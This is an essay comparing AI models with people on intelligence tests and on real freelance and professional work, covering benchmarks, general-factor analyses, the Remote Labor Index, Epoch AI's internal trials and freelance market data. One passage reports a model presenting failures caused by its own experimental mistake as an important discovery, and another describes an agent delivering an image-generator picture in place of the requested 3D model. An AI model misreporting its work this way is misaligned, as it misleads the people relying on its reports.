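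The results also reversed on Raven's matrices. In an earlier study, people had solved 81% of the picture puzzles. Haznitrama and colleagues used a version made of strings of characters. People solved only 43% of these when choosing from eight answers, and GPT-5 solved 54%, so by the text version GPT-5 was better at abstract reasoning. The human figures are rough, because this part of the study had only nine people per condition and the other parts had eleven. The models were from 2025, but *Humanity's First Exam* found that pictures were still the main weakness a year later.

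Psychologists normally use a test to compare two groups only after checking that it measures the same thing in both. A translated vocabulary test, for example, might be harder in one language, so a lower average would not mean that its speakers knew fewer words. The working-memory test seems to fail this check when the two groups are people and models, because a low score suggests a poor memory in a person but may mean poor vision in a model. So it is unsafe to assume that a test that indicates intelligence in people also indicates it in machines. Particular tests may do so, but somebody has to check whether models that do well on them also do well at other things.

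### Lookup tables and search engines

A more radical objection is that a machine could give any number of good answers without having any intelligence. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a team of programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store the list in a machine. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins exactly as the present one has, and prints its next line. The machine would pass any hour-long test of conversation, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

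Nobody could build such a machine. Even if only 100 of the thousands of words in an hour's conversation could vary, with ten sensible choices for each, the list would need 10^100 conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block knew this, but the machine only has to be conceivable to refute anyone who *defines* intelligence as giving sensible answers.

Block's imagined machine, which converses by looking up its lines, is a much weaker objection when answers are treated only as evidence of intelligence. If no real machine could hold a long conversation that way, a machine that does hold one must work differently. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters can store only a tiny fraction of the possible conversations. To respond sensibly to so many different remarks, a model has to use methods that work for many cases, including ones nobody has written down, rather than look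 up each reply as Block's machine does. One can still ask whether those methods amount to understanding.

A model could still look up some of its answers, as GPT-4 may have done with older programming problems. The best remedy is to test it on new problems. When Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, there was no proof to look up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. A new proof may still combine steps that appear in the training data, but so do many human proofs, and finding the right combination is usually the hard part. These results are good evidence of reasoning in mathematics and grid games, but weaker evidence about everything else.

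In a general-knowledge quiz, an ordinary adult with a search engine might beat a professor without one, but few people would conclude that the adult was smarter. Perhaps a language model is like that adult. However, Humanity's Last Exam uses questions chosen so that a quick web search would not answer them. A model that gets more than half of them right is therefore doing more than a quick search, although it may still rely heavily on what it has read.

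*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* considers the related problem of harnesses, the tools a company attaches to a model. If intelligence includes those tools, then a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The paper still recommends testing the whole system, since companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be hard to separate. It also recommends giving the people in the comparison the same tools as the AI. This seems right, because comparing an AI that can search the web with a person who can't may be useful to somebody who wants an answer, but it doesn't settle which is smarter.

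Equal access to the web doesn't make a model and a person alike, because even without it the model has much of what it learned from its training text. It would be odd to hold this against the model, since nobody discounts a professor's exam results for what the professor has read. But knowledge is only part of what people mean by being smart, and it is the part where a model has the greatest advantage.

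### The case against a single scale

Even if a model's answers are good evidence of intelligence, calling it "smarter than the average person" makes sense only if the model and the person can be placed in one ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that they cannot. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but hold that any way of weighting the enormous number of possible goals and environments is arbitrary. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula would give a very different result.

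Chilson and Schwitzgebel also do not think that human abilities provide a neutral standard. People find language easy and long arithmetic hard because of the kind of brain they have. They cannot detect electrical fields in water, and they need practice to recite a hundred digits of pi. They would seem rather unintelligent if they were judged on dolphin tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that testing a chess computer on human tasks risks the same unfairness, although they accept that the computer is narrower than a person by almost any plausible measure.

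Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence", in contrast to the familiar human kind. It combines abilities far above human level with abilities far below it, and even in a field where it excels it may make mistakes that few people would make. Image-recognition programs, for example, have confused a strawberry with a toy poodle. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a creature immune to them. On their view, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score shows whether an AI has general intelligence.

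This is persuasive about the absence of one correct formula, but comparisons can be true without one. Health has no correct formula either, but a marathon runner is healthier than someone in intensive care by any sensible formula. The strength of the objection depends on how often sensible formulas disagree. If a system's abilities all rose and fell together, the weights would make little difference. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that this matters, since they say that a single scale loses a great deal of information *to the extent that* the correlations between abilities are weak. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that these correlations are poor in people, but that is hard to reconcile with average correlations near 0.5. The correlations are stronger still among AI models.

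### The general factor in AI scores

Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in AI models by treating them like people taking a set of tests. They began with 3,862 models from a public website, removed near-copies, and analysed the scores of the remaining 591 on 12 tests, including reading, arithmetic word problems and specialised knowledge. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest, and larger models generally did better. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. An earlier analysis of 29 models found three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But comprehension correlated at 0.43 and 0.51 with the other two, so those results are also compatible with a general factor.

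The research group Epoch AI uses the same idea in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number so that it can compare models even when an old benchmark has become too easy. The index puts GPT-5 at 150 and Claude Fable 5, released ten months later, at about 162. The units have no meaning of their own, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* explains that a model's number predicts its scores on the 39 underlying benchmarks well. "Claudiness" is a joking name, taken from Anthropic's Claude models, for the main pattern in the scores that the number doesn't account for. In another analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

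Some of this agreement comes from progress over time. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age. Krakauer tried to remove this effect for 19 models and five benchmarks by subtracting the score that each model's release date would predict. The general factor accounted for 90% of the variation before the correction and 77% after it. Most of the factor therefore remains, though it may partly reflect companies training their models on much of the same text.

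Krakauer also thinks the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. But the first group contained eight models and the second only four, so this is a hint at most. He also subtracted the general factor and found mainly negative correlations in what was left, averaging −0.24. These are weak evidence of specialisation, because subtracting a shared component from five scores makes the remainders roughly cancel out, which by itself gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The remainders for two hard reasoning tests are better evidence, because they still rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.59.

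So there is good evidence for ranking AI models against one another on something like a single scale. Extending the scale to people is another matter. Suppose three models and a typical person take two tests, with these invented scores:

| | Academic questions | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 30 |
| Newer model | 75 | 45 |
| Newest model | 90 | 60 |
| Typical person | 30 | 95 |

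The two tests correlate perfectly among the models, so a single number is enough to rank the models and describe how each does on both tests. That number would not help compare the models with the person, who scores lower than every model on academic questions and higher than every model on pictures. A strong general factor among models is therefore compatible with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's idea of strange intelligence.

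Measuring people and machines on the same intelligence scale would require tasks to have roughly the same order of difficulty for both. Almost anyone who can answer graduate physics questions can also read the colours on a sign, so the physics questions count as harder for people. For some models, reading the colours is harder.

A general factor also does not show how intelligent the models are, since in people it appears among low scorers as well as high ones. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired from large amounts of training data.

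### Adding up GPT-5's abilities

*A Definition of AGI* compared models with people directly by scoring GPT-4 and GPT-5 in ten areas taken from a leading theory of human mental abilities. A well-educated adult would get full marks. Each area counts for 10 points, a weighting that Reynolds has criticised.

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
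| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total score was 57%, a little more than half that of a well-educated adult, but no such adult has its mix of abilities. It matched or nearly matched the adult at mathematics, writing and general knowledge, but could not store new long-term memories at all. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI at the time was narrower than well-educated people overall but far smarter at some tasks. They add that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

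The total also depends on how the ten scores are combined. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness, but the geometric mean does so much less. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score zero by this rule because each had at least one zero.

In Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, the ordinary average comes in for criticism because it can hide a disastrous weakness. Mental abilities depend on one another, so someone with no memory would have trouble learning or carrying out a long plan. Fourati therefore uses a family of averages:

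M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here, s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

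Choosing a range of rules is more cautious than choosing one, but the result is still somewhat arbitrary. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny number to avoid multiplying by zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% instead of 0. Making that number 1,000 times smaller would halve the mean to 8%, while raising GPT-5's score for storing memories from 0 to just 1% would increase it to about 39%. Fourati also argues that 24% is realistic because it is close to the roughly 18% that GPT-5's best version scored on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of reasoning. But two percentages on different scales can easily be close by coincidence.

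It is also unclear whether a complete failure in one area should rule out general intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories, yet he still scored above average on an IQ test. He needed care for the rest of his life, but most people would not say that the memory loss reduced his intelligence to nothing. Whether a strict rule makes sense depends on what the score is for. An assistant that has to remember a client's wishes for months cannot make up for a bad memory by being excellent at algebra, while a system that answers one-off questions hardly needs to remember them.

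The profile is now more than a year old. The website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% may not hold for the models of late 2026.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which sets out Google DeepMind's framework, proposes testing a system in ten areas, including attention, learning and social understanding, on questions its developers have not seen. A large sample of adults would take the same tests under the same conditions. The results would show what share of the sample the system beats in each area, and they need not be combined into a single score. This would be a much better basis for comparing an AI with the average person, but the paper profiles only hypothetical systems, and areas such as attention and learning still lack good tests.

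The paper also considers a system that scores above the median person in all ten areas, and describes it as matching at least half the sample. This understates the system's ability, because very few people are above the median at everything. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is near the human average, about one in eleven would be. Requiring an AI to reach the median in every area before calling it smarter than the average person would therefore set a standard that most people fail. A higher average alone is too weak a test, because an AI could pass it despite a serious disability.

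### Smarter at what, and than whom

The argument that an AI is smarter than people because it answers most questions well is strongest when it specifies which tasks and which people are being compared. The leading models of late 2026 answer written academic questions across many subjects better than the median adult, and almost certainly better than any one specialist across the whole range. Their results on new mathematics make it hard to attribute all of this to memory. But they are still unreliable at simple visual tasks, where an ordinary adult may do better.

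Whether AI models are smarter than the average person overall depends on how their results on different tasks are combined. Someone who averages over mostly written tasks can reasonably say they already are, while someone who requires competence in every area can reasonably say that nobody has shown this yet. The two could reach these conclusions from the same scores, without either being wrong about what the models can do.

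## How useful AI is on real work

Answering questions about architecture correctly doesn't show that an AI can produce drawings a builder can follow. To measure task usefulness separately from capability, testers have to collect real pieces of work and find out whether the people who need them would accept what an AI produces. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. AI models mostly scored much lower on such work than on academic questions, but the gap varied widely between tests.

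### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index because AI was improving fast on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but the economic value of these gains was unclear. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, or at Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes the test as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. Epoch AI also reviews the quality of benchmarks, and lists this one as having too little information to judge.

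Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the work that a paid professional delivered. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with its rectangular stone replaced by a pointed oval one, plus realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. An AI agent has to produce all of this without help. Human judges compare its work with the professional's. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they find the AI's work at least as good. Projects get no partial credit, so a ring with the right stone but clumsy prongs adds nothing to the score.

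When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for later models:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The best score therefore rose about sixfold in less than a year. With so few successes, chance could move Fable 5's score by four or five percentage points either way. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but the five-project gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so 15.8% probably understates what the best models of late 2026 can do.

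Some of the rise may also come from better harnesses. The three newest models worked on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent critiqued each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic had no more objections or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the critic because agents tend to overrate their own work, and says it improves the results. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which used the same harness. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high, but its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

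An automation rate of 15.8% could save clients less than 15.8% of their money, because the AI's attempts and the checking also cost money. Suppose a client tries Fable 5 first and hires a freelancer for $580 whenever it fails. Avoiding the freelancer's fee 15.8% of the time saves the client an average of about $92 per project, so trying the AI first is worthwhile only if the attempt and the checking together cost less than that. An attempt that used the full $150 would lose money, and so might a cheap attempt that took an expert two hours to check. This calculation assumes that failed work is worthless, which underestimates the savings if a freelancer can finish what the AI began. It also assumes that the client can recognise a failure, which is hard.

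### Why people still do the judging

In another project, a client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan with dimensions and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Designers normally make such pictures from a 3D model of the room, so that the pictures match the measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without surfaces. A client who looked only at the picture might not have noticed the problem until the builder asked for the model.

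Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. Human judges had accepted 3.3% of the work of four earlier models. The centre adjusted the automated judge's strictness until it accepted about the same share, then used it on two newer models. It accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects (17.9%), while people had accepted 15 (6.25%), so at least 28 of its acceptances were wrong by the human standard. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while people had accepted 8.33%. Its acceptance rates for the two models were 2.9 and 2.3 times the human rates.

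The centre's explanation is that judging this work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look at the shapes, and agents are still worst at operating such programs. This weakness probably did less damage with earlier models because so much of their work was visibly bad. As models improve, more of their failures look like successes until someone opens the files.

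The automated judge still put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it is useful for tracking which models are better but not for measuring how much work they can do. OpenAI found a smaller problem with the automated grader for GDPval, its test of professional work. The grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another.

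### Longer projects were not harder

On the Remote Labor Index, the models succeeded about as often on projects that take people a long time as on shorter ones, or slightly more often. This conflicts with the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. A popular way to describe an AI system's ability, by how long the tasks it can complete take a person, relies on that assumption.

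The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the unevenness of AI abilities. A skilled musician can write down a tune from a recording fairly quickly. Current models can't do this, or try out a fast computer game to see whether it plays well. But they can finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours. How long a person takes depends partly on how much there is to type or draw, and a machine can do both quickly.

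Despite this result, a project's length may still affect how hard it is for AI. The centre accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI within some fields, such as coding. If AI is better at coding than at music, and coding projects tend to be longer, then long projects could look no harder overall even though length makes each kind of project harder. The best model also succeeded only 38 times, so any one group of projects of similar length contains few successes. But the result does show that the hours people spend on freelance work aren't enough to estimate the share of it that AI will take over.

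### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Freelance projects are easier to test AI on than most jobs because the client has already written down what they want. Employees often have to work this out from past examples and what they know about their organisation. In October 2026, Epoch AI, the research group behind the Capabilities Index, tested whether AI could do the work of Epoch's employees. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of new studies (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

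In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI graded AI models' work against lists of requirements that it would also apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, which they still consider a failure because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

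The models did best at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. In one open-ended task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about the models, though its own mistake had caused them. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but made a crowded, hard-to-read chart, while a human designer made a simple one.

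A score of 65% can also be much further from success than it sounds. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and a model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all ten is that number multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

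A model that misunderstands a task will fail several requirements at once, so real requirements are not independent. Some are also harder than others, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models were mostly passing the easy ones. Still, the table shows how a model could improve steadily for a long time before its work fairly suddenly became acceptable. Hong and colleagues expect something like this, with people handing over one task after another as AI reaches the standard for each.

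Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI has already partly automated that task and removed it from the test. Removing such tasks is sensible for an organisation that wants to know what its staff must still do, but it makes the average score a poor measure of progress. If Epoch AI removes every task that AI masters, AI will always fail the test, even when most of the original work has been automated.

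In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard for an Epoch AI employee, including the two that ranked highest on the organisation's Epoch Capabilities Index, one of the best general scales of AI capability. One of these, Fable 5.2, had just set a record of 174 on the index, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*. In October, Fable 5.1 had scored 166 and GPT-6 Astra 169. Part of this rise may be due to a change in the index's statistical method, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists under 4 November.

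A person who can send the work back may find the same model very useful. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) describes trying Fable 5.2 on several large jobs. Mollick asked it to recreate a famously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it built a website covering 35 major works. Neither he nor other AI models found a major error. But the first version was a joyless 15-week slog, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable 5.2 didn't notice either problem, but it fixed each within minutes after Mollick complained. He thinks the finished site would have taken people months to make. A test that allows one attempt and no feedback would have scored only the first version, and counted it as a failure.

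Mollick chose the tasks himself and had no professional's work to compare the AI's with. His trials are therefore weaker evidence than Epoch AI's about whether AI can replace anyone, but better evidence about how much it can help someone who already knows what good work looks like.

### GDPval and the choice of tasks

OpenAI's GDPval gives much more favourable results. According to Clark in *Import AI 429*, it has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, including nursing, law, accounting and property management. People with an average of more than 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which come with reference files and call for documents, slides, spreadsheets or diagrams. Experts from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and rate the AI's as better, as good or worse.

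When OpenAI launched GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work at least as good as the professional's on 47.6% of tasks. GPT-5 followed with 38.8%. OpenAI also found that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than the experts. A month later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5%, although both tests used real professional work and human judges and counted ties as successes.

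The kind of work probably explains much of the difference. A language model can write a legal memo or fill in a spreadsheet directly, but to design a ring or animate an advertisement, it needs specialised software and has to check how the result looks. The person who writes each GDPval task also gathers the relevant files, which is often a large part of the job. An accountant and an animator could therefore reach opposite but correct conclusions about how useful the same models are for their own work.

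Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval covers the wrong fields. They object to choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity, finance, biology and law, and leaves out government and property. This is reasonable for following the leading models. But a care home that needs a reliable staff rota gains little from a model's ability to design chips, so choosing fields where expensive intelligence is worth its price will tend to make intelligence and usefulness look more alike than they are across the whole economy.

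The top-scoring model on GDPx, GPT-6.2 Astra, was poor at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar pattern on ordinary benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that it led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on a software-only version. A model that tops a general ranking but disappoints a software company may therefore have been less capable at software all along. Anyone testing whether usefulness differs from capability should compare each work score with a capability score from the same field.

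### What clients do with their money

Tests with judges depend on the judges' opinions of what a client would accept. Researchers can instead look at whether clients still hire people. OpenAI and Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, published a study of this on 10 November 2026. *Work at the Frontier* reports that demand is shifting as AI use grows, that clients are asking for new combinations of skills, and that projects involving AI have larger budgets and take more hours. The findings may well be right, but OpenAI sells the technology and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so both would benefit if people believed that AI changes freelance work without destroying it.

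Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), which summarises their working paper, reports that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. In those fields, freelancers' education, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired after ChatGPT appeared, while their hourly rates became better predictors. Clients seem to have become more willing to hire the cheaper freelancer.

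Demand appears to have fallen most for small and simple jobs. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on freelance platforms, notes that Upwork's managers acknowledged a clear effect of AI on contracts of $500 or less. According to the data firm Vollna, postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, but average income per contract fell by 13%. OpenAI's finding about larger budgets could still be true, since AI projects may pay more than other projects even though their average has fallen.

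These declines suggest that AI can be useful even when its work is worse than a professional's. A shop owner who uses ChatGPT to translate a product description may know that a translator would do it better and still find the free translation good enough. That translation would not count as a success on the Remote Labor Index, which requires the AI's work to be at least as good as the professional's. An automation rate can therefore overstate the savings for clients who can't check the work, and understate AI's usefulness to clients who would accept worse work for much less money.

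A fall in Upwork job postings doesn't precisely measure how useful AI is. Clients may have moved to another website or cut their spending because business was bad, and the fall across the whole market suggests a more general cause. Entry-level work fell more than other work, which is better evidence of an effect of AI, although other causes could also hit beginners hardest.

### A separate quality or a harder test

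AI may score low on tests of real work because these tests measure something that capability tests miss. GPT-5 scored 57% on the ten mental abilities in *A Definition of AGI*, but a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article points out that it automated only 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index. Alternatively, the tests of real work may just be harder capability tests. A student could similarly score 90% in school mathematics and 5% at university because the university material is harder.

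In favour of the second explanation, stronger models have generally done better. Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5 beat both. In Epoch AI's October test, the leading commercial models did best at coding and data analysis, while models that anyone can download struggled even there. But newer models are better at almost everything, so this would probably have happened under either explanation. It would be more informative to compare models that are about equally capable. Here are invented scores for four models:

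| Model | Capability index | Work score if work is a harder capability test | Work score if it also measures something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 4% | 4% |
| B | 160 | 10% | 18% |
| C | 162 | 12% | 6% |
| D | 174 | 25% | 22% |

Both columns of work scores rise from A to D, so testing only those two models would not distinguish the explanations. Only B and C can do that, because their capability is nearly the same. If work is just a harder test, their work scores should be nearly the same too. If B did three times as well as C, and did so again on a second set of projects with different judges, the capability index would be missing something. The software results for GPT-6 Astra show why the index would have to cover the right field.

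Only one existing result comes close to this comparison. GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index in October, but the two tied on Epoch AI's tasks. This fits the idea of a harder test, but one pair of models on 11 tasks is too little evidence to settle the question. The November finding doesn't settle it either, because a model that falls short of an employee's standard could need more of the same ability or something different.

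Better computer use might also help. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half as long. If trouble with software is what holds agents back on freelance projects, Astra should do clearly better than Sol on the Remote Labor Index. If it didn't, anyone defending the harder-test explanation would need to identify some other missing ability.

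These failures suggest that the models are weak at judging their own work. Astra mistook a flaw in its own experiment for a discovery, Fable 5.2 didn't notice that its course was dull, and the agents on the Remote Labor Index needed a critic because they judged their own work too favorably. Benchmarks with an answer key rarely reveal this weakness, since whoever wrote the key has already decided what counts as a good answer. At work, much of the job is deciding that for oneself. Usefulness and scores on capability tests both depend partly on things outside the model. Adding a critic helped the agents on the Remote Labor Index, and a better harness raised Astra's score on the games of ARC-AGI-3.

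Noticing one's own mistakes is an ability, however, and somebody could write a benchmark for it. Capability tests should predict performance at work better as they include more such abilities. On present evidence, most of the gap probably comes from abilities that the usual benchmarks leave out and from clients' all-or-nothing standard. That supports the harder-test explanation, provided that "harder" means testing judgement and self-criticism as well as asking more difficult questions.

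Some of the gap would still remain, because whether work is acceptable also depends on who asked for it. Mollick was unsure whether the dull course showed a weakness in Fable 5.2, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted. Another teacher might have been happy with 15 weeks of accurate lessons with tests and found the same website useful at the first attempt.

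## Why more intelligence need not bring proportionally more output

Even an AI whose work a client would accept may add little to the output of a company or a country. Errors build up over a long job, the model may lack knowledge that only the staff have, organisations change slowly, and production may be limited by physical inputs such as steel or floor space. Most of these obstacles weaken the effect of extra intelligence, but because errors build up over many steps, a small gain in capability can also be worth a great deal.

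### Errors over many steps

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to prepare a company's tax return, and one wrong step ruins it. If the agent gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes the return correctly about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). A second agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds about 98% of the time. The two agents would score only about three percentage points apart on a benchmark of single steps, but the company would have to redo nearly half of the first agent's returns and about one in fifty of the second's.

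As with Epoch AI's lists of requirements, steady progress brings little benefit for a long time, then a lot, then little again. A further improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% per step raises the success rate only from 98% to 99.8%. The large benefit comes later for longer jobs. For a return with 200 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from 82% to 98%.

Errors in real work are often reversible. If the 97% agent noticed and fixed nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy would rise to 99.7% per step, and it would finish 94% of the returns correctly. This is one reason the weak self-criticism that Epoch AI and Mollick observed does so much damage on long jobs.

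METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a person would need. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* reports that GPT-5 succeeded half the time on software tasks of 2 hours 17 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks of 26 minutes. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the 80% figure would be about 44 minutes, so some short tasks must be hard for reasons other than their length.

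Those figures date from 2025, and newer models can do much longer tasks. The gap between the two figures is still informative, because METR found that both task lengths were doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, a customer who needs 80% reliability has to wait almost a year and a half longer than one who needs only 50%, and a customer who needs 99% has to wait even longer.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

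A model can be intelligent and reliable and still lack the knowledge a job requires. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that tests built on self-contained tasks leave out most tacit knowledge (know-how that people use but can't state), along with knowledge of the particular setting.

Smith, writing on Noahpinion, gives the extreme example of Zeiss, a German company that makes mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith writes that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does it, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees. Neither a brilliant new engineer nor a brilliant AI model could work out these tricks just by thinking hard.

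Smith is nevertheless hopeful about this obstacle. A factory could give its workers smart glasses and sensor gloves, and an AI could combine the recordings and suggest small improvements to try. He thinks American refiners of rare earths might use this method to catch up with Chinese competitors, who have had four decades to learn their tricks. It could well work, and a smarter model would need fewer trials because it would choose better ones. But the factory would have to install the sensors first, and each trial would take as long as the chemistry takes.

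Windows on Theory calls the drop in performance from tidy benchmarks to untidy work a "messiness tax", and suggests that it may reduce the length of the tasks a model can handle by a constant factor. If the factor were four, a model that handled eight-hour tasks on a benchmark would handle two-hour tasks in an office. If the length doubles every six months, the office would be only a year behind the benchmark. A constant reduction would therefore delay usefulness without permanently separating it from capability. It is not known whether the factor is constant, and knowledge like Zeiss's seems more likely to block a model completely than to slow it down by a fixed amount.

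### Slow adoption

Most early evidence on AI at work comes from chatbots that employees used alongside their old routines. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) reviews several such studies. AI raised productivity by 15% to 56% in some occupations. But in a national survey of American adults in late 2024, people who used generative AI reported saving only 5.4% of their working time, or 1.4% when averaged across all workers. These figures imply that about a quarter of workers were using it. If everyone had used it with the same benefit, the saving would still have been only 5.4%, so slow adoption explains much of the gap between the average saving and the gains in those occupations, but not all of it.

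Time saved becomes extra output only if people use it for more work. A Danish study that used administrative records found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their time, and that adoption by firms had no effect on employment.

Larger gains often require a company to reorganise its work. Thomas Edison began experimenting with electric lighting in the 1870s, and electricity took about fifty years to transform factories and city life. Companies now face comparable changes in training, contracts and responsibility for mistakes. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* warns that adoption can come in bursts, so a long period with little visible effect does not mean the eventual effect will be small.

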